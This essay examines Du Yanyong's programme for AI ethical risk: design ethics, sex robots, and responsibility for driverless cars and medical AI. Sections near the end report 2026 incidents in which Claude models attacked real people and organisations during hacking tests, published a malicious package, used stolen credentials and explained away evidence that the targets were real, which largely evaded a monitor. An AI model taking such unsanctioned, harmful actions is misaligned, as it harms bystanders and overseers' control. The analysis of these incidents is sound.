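# Du Yanyong's proposals for controlling AI risk through design ethics and governance

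## Who Du Yanyong is and what his programme asks for

Du Yanyong (杜严勇, born 1976) is a Chinese philosopher of technology who writes on the ethics of robots and artificial intelligence. He is a distinguished professor in the School of Humanities at Tongji University in Shanghai. Much of his recent work concerns preventing ethical risk, the chance that developing or using a technology harms people's rights, dignity, safety or fair treatment, or damages social relations. He wants designers to consider moral values while they can still change a system, and he wants the people and organisations behind a machine to be held responsible for what it does. He also argues for ethical review of AI projects, backed by law, and for involving the public in judging the technology.

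Du, a native of Nanchong in Sichuan province, worked on robot ethics before turning to AI. In 2017 he was at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, working under a grant for research on robot ethics. His paper *On the Moral Responsibility in Robot Ethics* (2017) places responsibility for a robot's actions on people and institutions, however autonomous the robot becomes. The author page of the *Journal of Dialectics of Nature* still lists him under that university's School of Marxism. "Dialectics of nature", a phrase from an unfinished book by Friedrich Engels, is the traditional Chinese name for the philosophy of science and technology, which helps explain the affiliation. The journal covers the philosophy, history and sociology of science and technology.

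By June 2022 Du was at Tongji. A major project of the National Social Science Fund of China, a state fund for the humanities and social sciences, has since paid for some of his work. The project, whose title translates as "Research on preventing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence" (number 20&ZD041), funded Yang and Du's *The Ethical Washing in AI and Its Governance* (2025), a study of how companies use misleading information to look ethical. Yang Jin, the first author, was a doctoral student at Tongji. The paper appeared in a special issue on the ethical governance of AI that Du planned. The two other articles in the issue help explain his programme, partly because they do not always fit it.

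### Ethical risk, ethical design and ethical governance

An AI system can pose ethical risks even when it works as its engineers intended. For example, a hiring program that learns from a company's past decisions may rank women lower if managers used to prefer men. Yang and Du list the ethical risks that worry the public: violations of privacy and dignity, bias and discrimination, and damage to social justice. They also stress scale. AI is a general-purpose technology with very many potential users, so a fault that would stay local in another product can spread into many parts of life.

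Ethical design means considering moral values while designing a system, so that they shape what it can and cannot do. A small example is a home speaker with a physical switch that disconnects the microphone. While the microphone is disconnected, the buyer does not have to trust a written promise from the manufacturer not to listen. The best-known method is value-sensitive design, which the American information scientist Batya Friedman developed to identify the values a technology affects and turn them into design requirements.

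Ethical governance covers the norms, committees and procedures that an organisation or society uses to control ethical risks. A hospital practises it when its ethics committee has to approve a diagnostic program before doctors use it, and when patients know where to complain. In the note that opens Du's special issue, ahead of Xia's *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the editors divide research on governing AI into an ethical and a legal branch. They expect the ethical branch to remain important for a long time because it is more flexible and can react faster. For example, a committee can rewrite its guidelines in a few weeks, while a legislature may need years to amend a statute.

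China's official example is a set of ethical norms for AI that a national committee on AI governance issued on 25 September 2021. The announcement, *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2024 reprint) ("Ethical Norms for New Generation AI Released"), gives their purpose as building ethics into the whole life cycle of AI. The norms cover four kinds of activity: management (including planning, regulation and supervision), research and development (including making products), supply (from production to sales), and use (including buying and operating a system). They set six basic requirements, including fairness, privacy, human control and clear responsibility, and 18 more specific ones for the four activities. They therefore apply to an ordinary buyer of an AI product as well as to the laboratory that built it. But the committee offers the norms as ethical guidance, which is much weaker than law, and Du's programme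 has to deal with that weakness.

### The goals and tasks of 2022

Du set out the programme in *An Analysis of Fundamental Issues in the Research of Artificial Intelligence Ethical Risk Prevention* (2022), published in *Frontiers of Philosophy in China* (volume 17, issue 2, pages 258–275). In the abstract, he gives research on preventing AI's ethical risks three strategic goals: to clarify what the risks are, take "flexible and effective measures" against them, and provide ethical support for the development of AI technology. He gives top priority to four tasks: broadening the theoretical foundation, evaluating ethical risks, realising ethical design, and solving the core ethical risks.

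Du describes the research as still at an initial stage. Two years earlier, Wang Yanyu (2020), a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had made a similar point in *人工智能风险研究* ("Research on AI Risk"), saying that the study of AI risk urgently needed opening up and urging scholars to make it a speciality of its own. Wang was more pessimistic than Du about existing ways of governing risk. He argued that they would largely fail to contain the growth of future AI risks, partly because ethical constraints do not hold and companies fail to govern themselves. He also counted strong AI, a hypothetical system with general intelligence, among the major future risks. Yang and Du list more immediate harms, which concern what a product does to its users or to the people it is used to judge.

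The third goal is probably the most revealing of the three, because Du presents ethical research as a way to help AI develop in the long term as well as to protect its users. In the 2025 paper, Yang and Du argue that if nobody governs the ethical failings of AI products, the public may stop accepting them, which would slow technical progress and hurt the companies and research institutes that make the products.

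In the abstract of his 2022 article on sex robots, Du calls for a bottom line that development and use may not cross. Yang and Du also hold that explicit red lines, such as a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, help to prevent ethical risks. One can object that a philosopher with Du's starting point will always look for an acceptable way to build a thing and will seldom ask whether anyone should build it. The objection has some force, but given these limits it doesn't describe Du very well. His goals do lack a rule for cases in which supporting the development of AI conflicts with holding a red line, and a list of goals cannot settle who should decide which gives way.

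The second goal has a similar tension between "flexible" and "effective". Ethical norms are flexible because they have no slow legal procedure behind them, but this also makes them easy to ignore. Wang's doubts about ethical constraints fully apply here. Du seems aware of the problem, since three years later he and Yang recommended more detailed legal provisions on testing, assessing and tracing the ethical quality of AI products, conceding that flexible measures need fixed rules to support them.

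### Whether the order of the tasks matters

Du introduces the four tasks with "such as" and gives all of them top priority, so he is ranking them above other work and not necessarily against one another. He lists theory first, then evaluation, design and the solution of the core risks, but in the abstract he gives no argument for doing them in that order.

Still, it is easy to make a case for this order. An engineer cannot design against a risk that nobody has assessed, and an assessor needs some theory of what counts as harm. For example, whether the hiring program treats women unfairly depends on what fairness requires, and people who agree on every number in its output can disagree about that. But harms often come to light before anyone has a theory of them, and researchers who waited for one would respond late. Du hasn't followed the order strictly himself, since he was assigning responsibility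 for robots five years before he published the list.

The articles in his special issue show how much work the first two tasks involve. Xia, a philosopher at Beijing Normal University, examines the theory behind ethical design. The usual aim, which AI researchers call value alignment, is to make a machine's values agree with human ones. Xia collects several objections to it. People of the same period and community hold conflicting moral views, so there is no single set of human values to align with. Values also change over time, and a machine built around today's dominant values may further marginalise other people's. On the technical side, he adds that much of what people know about decent behaviour, such as how far to stand from a stranger in a lift, is practical know-how that nobody has written down, so designers cannot simply encode it or feed it in as text.

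Xia's proposal is far more radical than anything in Du's abstract. He would have engineers build machines with vulnerable bodies, which would form values of their own, and then seek a "symbiosis" in which humans and machines benefit from and recognise each other. He admits that such machines could turn out hostile. Du's programme doesn't require any of this, but it does need an answer to the moral half of Xia's critique, which is about whose values a designer should build in. That question will remain as AI systems improve, while the technical half will become outdated because it depends on what the systems can do now.

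Zhang, Zhou and Zheng addressed this question in *Analysis on Measurement of Value Sensitivity with Artificial Intelligence Among Public*, the third article in the issue, by surveying the public about the values at stake in AI. They used a statistical model that combines several survey answers to estimate an attitude that cannot be observed directly, then relates that attitude to traits such as age. Transparency ranked first, followed by fair algorithms, job security and the assignment of responsibility. People's answers differed significantly by age and education, but not by sex or occupation.

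This evidence is useful to a designer, but it isn't enough to evaluate risks. Zhang and colleagues found no widespread concern about information security, but that doesn't mean leaks of personal data are a minor risk. People may worry little about a danger because they know little about it. The finding is also hard to reconcile with the neighbouring article, where Yang and Du state that fear of AI makes consumers especially attentive to protecting their information. For this they cite a study of users who ignore privacy policies, which is weak support at best. Du was right to treat evaluation as a separate task, given that two papers in one issue can differ on whether the public cares about information security.

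The last task, solving the core ethical risks, is the vaguest. Du does not identify these risks in the abstract, and the closest substitute is the 2025 list of privacy, dignity, bias and justice. He and Yang are clearer about the role of AI ethicists like themselves, who they think should work closely with scientists and regulators and propose measures specific enough to carry out. Du had been moving in this direction since at least 2021, when he and Wu Hong wrote an article on taking AI ethics from principles to action.

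Du's cases can be used to check whether he meets that standard himself. Sex robots test his idea of ethical design, because he proposes building moral considerations into the machine and has to show how that would change it. For driverless cars and medical AI, the hard part is the second goal, effective measures, because a duty does little if a designer, a manufacturer, a doctor and a user can each blame another after an accident. Ethics washing makes both risk evaluation and the flexible side of governance harder, because a company that knows far more about its product than any outsider can satisfy a soft norm on paper without reducing the risk.

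## Ethics in the design of machines, with sex robots as the case

A sex robot is a human-like robot sold for sexual use, often with software that lets it hold a conversation. Companies had already begun to develop and sell such robots when Du (2022) reviewed the arguments about them in *The Ethical Debates About Sex Robots and Its Reflections*. He notes in the abstract that in surveys from many countries some people, though not a high percentage, think they would have sex with a robot. He was therefore writing about a fairly small market, and designers could still change its products.

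The main disputes in his review concern the objectification of women, consent and rape, deception and self-deception, social isolation, and whether to campaign against sex robots altogether. In the abstract, Du only names these disputes, but the arguments are well known. Critics fear that the owner of a machine with a woman's body, always available and never unwilling, will come to see women the same way. A robot can't consent, and although ignoring that doesn't wrong the robot, a man who acts out a rape on it may be rehearsing a real one. A robot that says it loves its owner deceives him, unless he knows better and goes along with it, in which case he deceives himself. Some people expect owners to withdraw from human company, while others reply that many likely buyers are already lonely.

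Designers can address only some of these objections. They can easily change what the robot says about love, but it is much harder to see which feature would satisfy someone who objects to the whole idea of a purchasable woman. That person will probably prefer the campaign to design changes.

In the paper's abstract, Du wants future research to build on positive sexuality, positive psychology and positive technology, which are approaches to studying how sex, the mind and machines can contribute to a good life, as well as what goes wrong. He also makes four proposals: build sex robots as artificial moral agents, fix a bottom line for development and use, improve the ethical norms, and set up a comprehensive system of risk prevention. These proposals stop short of a general ban, and the abstract doesn't specify where the bottom line lies. Robots with the bodies of children are an obvious candidate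 for prohibition, even if they are designed to behave ethically.

### A robot that can refuse

An artificial moral agent is a machine that takes moral considerations into account when it acts, whether or not anyone can blame it. Du holds people and institutions responsible for what a robot does, so he isn't proposing to shift the blame onto it. Yan (2019), in *Robot Ethics*, reports a distinction between robot ethics, which is about how people should design and treat robots, and machine ethics, which is about how a machine can behave morally towards people. Du's bottom line belongs to robot ethics, while his artificial moral agents belong to machine ethics and require much more work from engineers.

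The obvious way to build ethics into a sex robot is to design it to refuse some acts. It might stop responding when its owner acts out violence. The purpose would be to affect the owner, who would no longer be practising on something that accepts everything, and not to protect the robot, which would have no will of its own.

Engineers can try to build such a machine from the top down, by programming a moral theory or rule chosen in advance, or from the bottom up, by letting it learn norms from its surroundings. Wang Liang, who takes these terms from the ethicist Wendell Wallach and his colleagues, prefers the bottom-up approach because real situations are too complex for fixed rules. This approach looks like a bad idea for a sex robot, even if it may be right in general, because the robot would learn in private from the one person whose habits its refusal should restrain. *Research on Ethical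 Risks and Responsible Innovation Governance of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (He, 2024) describes how Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from the people who talked to it, picked up their hostility towards ethnic minorities. Microsoft withdrew it in less than a day.

There is also a risk of giving the robot too large a moral role. Ho (2020) argues that the moral rules for people do not apply unchanged to robots. Because robots lack personhood and cannot take part in relationships between persons, he would restrict their paternalism, or interference with someone for his own good, more strictly than that of humans. A friend may tell a man that he should see people more often. If Ho is right, a sex robot has less standing to press him about it, and Du's artificial moral agent should have a narrow role, such as declining certain acts, and not interfere in the rest of its owner's life.

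### From a value to a design requirement

None of this explains how an engineer gets from a worry such as deception to a line in a specification. Friedman's value-sensitive design offers a procedure. Its ideas go back to a 1992 paper that she wrote with Peter Kahn, and Zhang and colleagues describe its three kinds of investigation:

- **Conceptual:** designers work out which values the product touches and what those values mean in this setting. A value here is whatever a person or group considers important.
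- **Empirical:** they study the people and surroundings in which the product will operate, for instance through interviews or surveys.
- **Technical:** they check how existing features support or hinder the values, then design features that support them better.

Friedman and her colleagues also propose 17 specific methods, such as analysing direct stakeholders, who use the product, and indirect stakeholders, who don't use it but are affected by it. *Value-Sensitive Design for AI Technologies*, a conceptual paper that draws on research with social robots, recommends the approach for machines of this kind.

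In an invented example, a company is designing a companion robot for adults who live alone, and it starts from the value of honesty. In the conceptual investigation, the designers decide that honesty means the owner should never sincerely believe that the robot has feelings for him. They don't ban all pretence, because some buyers want a pretend partner and know what they are getting. They also list the owner's children and friends as indirect stakeholders, since these people will notice if he stops calling.

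For the empirical investigation, the company lends prototypes to thirty people for two months. Most enjoy the affectionate talk. Four come to believe that the robot suffers when they go out, and two of them have cancelled visits because of this belief.

The technical investigation traces the belief to one feature, a set of greetings such as "I was so lonely without you". The designers write two requirements. The robot must never claim to have suffered from the owner's absence, and when he sincerely asks whether it has feelings, it must drop the role and say that it does not. Testers can check the first requirement by searching the robot's output. The second is harder, because the robot has to tell a sincere question from one asked as part of a game. To do that, the company would need something like Du's artificial moral agent.

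The procedure leaves many choices to the designers, who could have started from pleasure or privacy and ended up with a different robot. Cheon and Su, in *Integrating Roboticist Values into a Value Sensitive Design Framework for Humanoid Robots*, point out that researchers have studied users' needs at length but paid relatively little attention to the values of roboticists. That seems a serious omission for sex robots, because so much of the dispute is about how their makers picture women.

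Responsible innovation covers the whole project, including whether to continue it. Following the work of Richard Owen and Jack Stilgoe, He describes four parts. Anticipation means asking early on what effects and risks an innovation could bring. In reflection, the people involved examine their own assumptions and the limits of what they know, so a company that expects its robots to relieve loneliness would ask what evidence it has. Deliberation brings users, critics and the wider public into the discussion on equal terms. Response means changing the project in light of what the participants learn, and according to He, Owen considers it the most important part. Meetings with women's groups, for example, will make no difference if the company has already committed to its design.

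Du does not adopt either method by name in his abstract. His interest in preventing risks resembles anticipation, and the opening note of his 2025 special issue commends the public survey based on value-sensitive design as an important reference for ethical governance, which shows sympathy with the method but not that he has adopted it. Other Chinese authors refer to it more explicitly. Luo and Li, in *The Possibility of Responsibility Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, want to use value-sensitive design to embed ethical principles in AI systems, and Zhang and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Zhang Haopeng and Xia Baohua that applies it to artificial moral agents. Combining Du's proposal with value-sensitive design is probably the best way to fill it in, since the method supplies steps towards his goal.

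### What a ranking of values can tell a designer

Zhang and colleagues attempted the empirical investigation for AI in general with their survey in the special issue. In 2023 they collected 1,052 valid responses to an online questionnaire. Respondents rated nine values, and the average ratings all fell between 3.48 and 3.79 out of 5, so people barely distinguished between the values when rating them directly.

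The published ranking comes instead from their statistical model, known as a multiple indicators and multiple causes (MIMIC) model. The attitude it estimates is a person's overall sensitivity to values in AI, *S*, which the team inferred from three indicators: how broadly people recognise the values, how important they judge them, and whether they expect them to last. They then estimated how well the nine ratings, *x*₁ to *x*₉, predict it:

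*S* = γ₁*x*₁ + γ₂*x*₂ + … + γ₉*x*₉ + error

The values are ranked by their coefficients γ, which the team put on a common scale. Transparency ranked first and the assignment of responsibility fourth, followed by human agency, emotional balance and "value choice" (whether a system's goals match human moral standards). The coefficients for information security and ecological protection were not statistically significant.

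A large coefficient for transparency means that people who rated transparency higher also tended to have a higher *S*, with their other eight ratings held constant. The coefficients therefore don't rank what people care about most. If everyone worried equally about leaks of personal data, that worry could not explain differences between people, and the coefficient for information security would not reflect it. So the survey is even weaker evidence of public indifference to data leaks than it first appears.

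The differences by age and education may be more useful. Respondents aged 17 or under and those aged 56 or over were significantly more sensitive than those aged 18 to 55. Sensitivity also rose with education and was highest among postgraduates. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the older group is especially worried about personal data, which doesn't fit well with their own result for information security. They also recruited partly by convenience and by asking respondents to pass the questionnaire on, which doesn't support their claim that the sample is representative of the public.

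A company making companion robots could reasonably conclude from this that it shouldn't interview only people in their thirties. But it should not copy the order of the values into its specification, because emotional balance came sixth in a survey about AI in general and would presumably matter far more in a machine that tells a lonely man it loves him. No ranking could settle the trade-off in the illustration either, where more honesty spoils a fiction the buyer knowingly paid for.

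### Whether designers can build ethics in

In *Before Ethical Thoughts*, Xu (2026) argues that ethicists often ask the impossible of machine learning. He considers dependence on data, bias and opacity to be innate technical defects that exist before any ethical question arises. For example, a program that groups people by similarity must give some features more weight than others, and in that sense it is biased even when its data are perfect. Developers often cannot trace how a large neural network reached a result, and this is usually not because they are hiding anything. Xu therefore wants ethicists to deal with the consequences of these defects instead of trying to remove them.

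Xu is right that nobody can build a learning system without preferences, but somebody still chooses which ones. Suppose the companion robot learns from how long its owner talks to it. It will come to favour whatever keeps him talking, including pleading with him to stay, but the company could have trained it on a different measure. Xu himself traces some bias to the data and to the developers. He also endorses "envelopment", Scott Robbins's idea of restricting where a system operates, what goes into it and what can come out, so that the results stay acceptable even if its inner workings remain opaque. Setting those limits before the product goes on sale is ethical design by Du's standard. Xu's objection holds only as a warning against promising an unbiased or fully transparent machine.

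Xia's case for symbiosis is a more fundamental objection, but he declines to choose between symbiosis and value alignment. He thinks alignment suits limited AI and symbiosis suits a future superintelligence with its own aims. The sex robots in Du's review are limited AI, so Xia's argument gives no reason to drop ethical design for them.

Xia's alternative, which recognizes a machine's intrinsic value as well as its usefulness, would also make Du's case harder. If a company built a sex robot with the vulnerable body and the values of its own that Xia describes, the dispute about consent would concern the robot as well as what its owner is learning to do to women. Selling the robot would also look a lot like selling a person.

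Wang and Chen (2025), in *From “Accord with Ethical Design” to “Start from Ethical Design”*, distinguish design that accords with morality from design that proceeds from it. This echoes Kant's contrast between acting in line with duty and acting from duty. In the paper's abstract, they argue that embedding human principles or norms in a machine only produces a human morality, whereas embedding a moral foundation could let the AI develop its own. They prefer the second approach but call the two complementary and want to use both to help prevent immoral behaviour.

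Du doesn't specify in his abstract which kind of artificial moral agent he wants. For a product on sale, though, there is good reason to begin with conduct, because a tester can check whether the robot stops when it should. It is far from clear how anyone could test whether it stopped out of a morality of its own.

### Moral answers and conduct

A 2026 incident is relevant here, although it did not involve a robot. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5, a language model from the company Anthropic, when the model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment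 failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode in a simulation. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its work so far, all suggesting or stating that the target was a real person outside the exercise or that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the target. With about four additions, it answered more often than not that an attack would do harm and was out of bounds. But when allowed to continue, it kept attacking in every sample, even with all 16 additions. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people, though for some models this mismatch between answers and actions depended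 on how the researchers phrased the question.

So an engineer who tested an artificial moral agent by asking it moral questions could approve a machine that behaves badly. The percentages come from a hacking test with the safeguards off, which is too different from a companion robot in a flat for them to apply there. But Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, and a companion robot would interact with its owner for months. Its maker would have to watch what it does over a long trial, as in the illustration, and give little weight to its answers about manipulation.

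The finding gives more support to Du's conclusion. When the researchers also added a section explicitly telling the model not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 samples. This prohibition was far more effective than 16 pieces of evidence from which the model could have inferred that it shouldn't attack. Three in 25 is still much too often for something that must never happen, though a developer would normally put such a rule in the original instructions, where it might work better.

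Wang and Chen could take some encouragement from this, because the model could state the right principle without acting on it. But their own approach would face the same difficulty. The model often justified its attacks with bad arguments that the target was simulated, so neither its answers nor its reasoning would reliably show whether it had a moral foundation. UK AISI holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected, which is close to the envelopment that Xu recommends. In a companion robot, that could mean motors too weak to injure anyone and no access to the owner's bank account.

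## The duties of engineers, companies and users, with driverless cars and medical AI as the cases

Even a carefully designed machine will sometimes injure someone. In his 2017 article in *Studies in Science of Science*, Du holds people and institutions responsible for such harm, because a robot cannot bear moral responsibility alone, even with greater autonomy and learning ability. His abstract lists designers, manufacturers, users, government bodies and other organisations, and he wants specific mechanisms for holding them to their duties. Without these mechanisms he expects "organised irresponsibility", the German sociologist Ulrich Beck's term for a situation in which many bodies contribute to a harm and nobody can hold any of them to account.

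Luo and Li discuss Tesla's Autopilot, driver-assistance software whose sensors may misread an obstacle in extreme weather. They write that in several accident investigations Tesla has stressed that Autopilot is only a "Level 2" system, which means that the driver must watch the road throughout. The driver can reply that the name suggested otherwise, and that people become less alert after long use of such a system. If a supplier made the sensor and a regulator approved the car, each of the four parties can blame another.

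Du proposes making each party's duties clear. He doesn't describe his mechanisms in his abstract, but they would have to include a reliable record of events. Dai Yibin, writing in the *Xinmin Evening News* (2025), describes Chinese ethics rules that require logs covering data, algorithms, models and systems, so that investigators can trace a fault to a particular step and identify the person responsible.

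### What legal scholarship on driverless cars can support

Du reports that most legal scholars thought the manufacturer, seller and user should be liable for accidents involving driverless cars, and that the car itself could not be liable. In the English abstract, he takes this to "prove the rationality" of his own distribution of moral responsibility, which is too strong a conclusion.

Courts can order people to compensate others for reasons other than blame. Liu (2025) explains in *Discussion on the impact of artificial intelligence on the principle of attribution* that Chinese law on medical injuries generally requires fault, but also includes presumed fault and no-fault liability. Under a no-fault rule, a company may owe compensation even if it took every reasonable precaution. Legislators may prefer such a rule because the company can insure itself more easily than its victims can. Scholars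 can therefore agree that a carmaker should pay without agreeing that it did anything wrong.

The same applies to leaving out the car. A lawyer can ignore the car, whatever its moral status, because it has no money and a fine would not deter it. If legislators gave every car legal personality and an insurance fund, that would change the legal answer without affecting the moral question.

Unlike Du's moral list, the legal scholars' list includes sellers and leaves out designers. Leaving out designers makes sense in law, where an employer usually pays for its engineers' mistakes, but an engineer who hid a known fault is morally responsible no matter who pays. The legal scholarship shows that victims can get compensation without anyone treating the machine as a defendant, but Du needs a separate argument for the moral claim.

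### The responsibility gap

Even if Du is right that a robot can't bear responsibility alone, there may be harms for which nobody is responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create such cases, and called this the responsibility gap. It is fair to blame people only for what they could foresee and control. A machine that keeps learning after it is sold may pick up behaviour that its engineers did not program and could not have predicted, and its owner knows even less about it than they do. If the engineers were careful and the owner followed the instructions, it would be unfair to blame either of them.

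Philosophers disagree about whether the gap exists. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, argues that autonomous AI does not cause one. The easiest reply for Du is that engineers who release a machine knowing it will behave unpredictably have knowingly taken a risk. The owner of a bad-tempered dog can't predict whom it will bite, but he may still be to blame for letting it loose. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, asks who, if anyone, is responsible for harms of this kind. Even if nobody foresaw a harm, a more careful engineer might have.

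This reply narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Some risks are worth taking, and someone will sometimes be hurt even when engineers have handled the risk as well as anyone could. Du should probably concede that nobody is to blame in such a case.

The concession would only slightly weaken Du's position if his main concern is forward-looking responsibility, the duty to foresee and prevent harm. In 2018 he published an article on this kind of responsibility in AI research. A company that sells a learning machine can have a duty to monitor it, investigate near misses and withdraw it if necessary, whether or not anyone deserves blame for the first accident. After that accident, the company can also foresee the next one, so the responsibility gap shrinks as people learn from accidents.

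Luo and Li's theory differs from Du's, but their proposals add detail to these duties. Luo and Li ask designers to use value-sensitive design; users to understand the risks, stay critical of the output and report problems; and lawmakers to define each party's responsibility. For example, a driver who reports that his car brakes for shadows has met his duty to report problems, and the manufacturer can no longer claim that it didn't know.

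### Medical AI and the doctor's judgement

Duties are harder to divide when a machine influences the person who has to check it. Accounts of responsibility traditionally describe people whose actions have clear, direct consequences, according to *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but technology also affects how people make decisions. Lv and Du (2026) examine a case of this in *Ethical Dilemmas and Governance of Paternalism in Medical Artificial Intelligence*. In their abstract, they accept that medical AI may be justified in managing data and supporting decisions. But they warn that it is becoming paternalistic, which can restrict the autonomy of patients and doctors, work against the patient's good, and make decisions less reliable and less fair.

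In an invented example, a hospital program ranks treatments for a pianist with cancer by expected survival. It recommends a drug that often damages the nerves in the fingers, and lists a gentler treatment on a page that few people open. She might gladly give up a few months of life to keep playing, but the program makes its recommendation without her input. Her doctor suspects that she would prefer the gentler treatment, but he has to write a justification for departing from the recommendation, and he expects trouble if she dies early. The program leaves both of them with less choice than before, even though nobody has forbidden anything.

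Lv and Du propose four remedies. Patient empowerment would mean asking the pianist what matters to her before the program ranks anything. A moderated form of physician authority would let her doctor make up for the machine's limitations without deciding everything for her. Technical refinement could add nerve damage to the ranking. The fourth is a more balanced and collaborative relationship among doctor, patient and machine, which they describe in Chinese as democratic.

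These remedies can conflict. The pianist may trust the program more than her doctor, and Lv and Du's abstract gives no rule for that case. If autonomy matters as much as they think, she should make the final decision after the doctor has explained why he disagrees. Du's word "democratic" is also odd, since a machine that can't bear responsibility has no obvious claim to a vote. The proposal makes more sense as a way to give patient and doctor a real chance to question the machine.

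That chance depends on the hospital, which has to give doctors enough time and information. Otherwise a doctor who signs is answerable for a decision he could hardly have changed. Liu proposes that legislators impose compliance duties on AI operators, because the usual liability rules no longer fit once a highly autonomous system has fundamentally changed the chain of causes. In the pianist's case, these duties would put pressure on whoever runs the program and can correct the ranking.

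### Whether machines can share responsibility

Holding only people responsible may seem arbitrary when a machine influences a decision this much. Dai (2020), in *On the Ethical Responsibility of Artificial Intelligence*, rejects both the view that intelligent machines are slaves and the view that they are moral agents in their own right. He proposes an "extended agent" that includes non-human entities, and would assign responsibility to all parties connected with the machine. This proposal is appealing in the pianist's case because the program, the doctor and the hospital's paperwork produced the decision together, and blaming one of them alone would misdescribe what happened.

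But responsibility that belongs to everyone can easily become the organised irresponsibility that Du fears. An extended agent can't apologise or pay compensation, so its human members have to, and they need to know what each owes. Dai could avoid the problem by making every member fully responsible, as when a court lets a victim recover the whole sum from any one of several wrongdoers, but he doesn't specify this in his abstract.

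Luo and Li have a more developed theory. Drawing on the Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek, they argue that technology mediates between people and the world by making some things more noticeable and others less so, and by encouraging some actions and inhibiting others. They expect AI to develop from a tool into a collaborator and then a "quasi-subject". They see early signs of the last stage in Hangzhou's City Brain, which retimes traffic lights in response to live data. They concede that existing systems differ essentially from true moral subjects, and they base their argument on mediation rather than likeness to humans. They spread responsibility across a network of designers, users, technical systems and social surroundings.

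Luo and Li are right about mediation, and the hidden page in the pianist's program is a good example. But a wide, straight road also leads drivers to speed, and nobody holds the road responsible, though the engineers who designed it may be held responsible. City Brain is also weak evidence, since a system can adjust traffic lights without having purposes of its own. When they turn to practice, Luo and Li ask that AI systems be explainable and open to human intervention, and people and institutions have to make them so. This brings them very close to Du's position.

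Du wants sex robots to be artificial moral agents, which is consistent with his denying robots responsibility. Trainers teach guide dogs to disobey an owner who tells them to step into traffic. The dog responds to something that matters morally, but if it fails, people question its training rather than blame the dog. To be responsible, it would have to understand why the rule exists and be able to answer for breaking it. Du can deny robots responsibility on the same grounds, although he would have to stop doing so if a machine ever met that standard. His Chinese wording, that robots cannot bear responsibility "independently", leaves room for them to share it, whereas in English he simply assigns it to people.

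Combining the two positions is still risky in practice, because an owner who believes that his machine has moral judgement may stop using his own, much as drivers of self-driving cars stop watching the road. A company that sells artificial moral agents therefore has an extra duty to tell buyers what the machine will not detect.

### The Claude incidents of 2026

Du's scheme is harder to apply to four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, separate from the UK AISI test. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. Each model had to find a piece of information hidden on a fictional target. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment and left it connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published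 a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it within an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

Irregular, an outside company, designed and ran the environment, so it had a duty to seal it off. It also chose a fictional target with the same name as a real company's website, which Claude Opus 4.7 then attacked. Anthropic wrote a prompt that set no limits on where to search. Neither company knew about the open connection. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that checking the internet paths before the tests and monitoring the logs live would have helped to reveal it sooner.

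Anthropic's engineers also had duties as designers of the model. They trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that reward a model for accepting that it can't complete a task. They chose the version without these exercises, partly because employees found it much more usable and the difference in safety tests was small. Anthropic now considers this choice a mistake that probably contributed to the model's misbehaviour.

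Government bodies, which Du includes in his list, could set minimum standards for such tests. In this case Anthropic wrote its own afterwards. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to check before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, to confirm that the task can be solved, and to have a monitor that can end the run. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as descriptions that may turn out to be false.

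Du's scheme works well for these preventive duties but is much less useful for assigning blame. His roles overlap, since Anthropic designed the model, manufactured it and used it in the test. He also offers no rule in the abstract for dividing responsibility between two companies when either could have caught the error. Anthropic wrote in July that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", following the engineering custom of reviewing failures without assigning blame. This is a good way to make sure that somebody does the repairs, but it doesn't settle what each company owes the organisations that Claude broke into.

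The model's own part is harder still to judge. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's values, because the models apparently believed that everything was simulated. By September it had concluded that Mythos 5 had explained away strong evidence to the contrary, which shifts some responsibility from the people who set up the test to those who trained the model. The engineers found no single root cause. They had reported milder forms of the behaviour before, but nothing in their pre-release tests indicated that it could be this severe.

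Du can identify who should have looked for the problem, but not how much looking would have cleared them of blame. When the engineers tried one of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, on the incident, it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. It relied on the model's reasoning that nothing was real, and flagged about half when that reasoning was removed. Ignorance will be a weaker excuse next time. In a simulated version of the exercise, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still took severely harmful actions in about a third of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5.

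## Ethical review, law and public participation, with ethics washing as the case

In their 2025 paper, Yang and Du use the term "ethics washing" for when a company appears to meet its duties without meeting them. The Italian philosopher Luciano Floridi had earlier coined "ethics bluewashing", by analogy with greenwashing, in which a firm exaggerates what it does for the environment. Yang and Du drop "blue" because the colour has no natural link to digital ethics.

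They describe ethics washing as a sequence in which a product raises an ethical problem, the company takes some action that doesn't solve it, and the company then uses misleading information to make the action look like a solution. In an invented example, a lender's program unfairly turns down applicants from poor districts. The lender sets up an ethics committee that meets twice a year and never examines the program, then advertises its loans as "ethically reviewed" while the program continues to treat those applicants unfairly.

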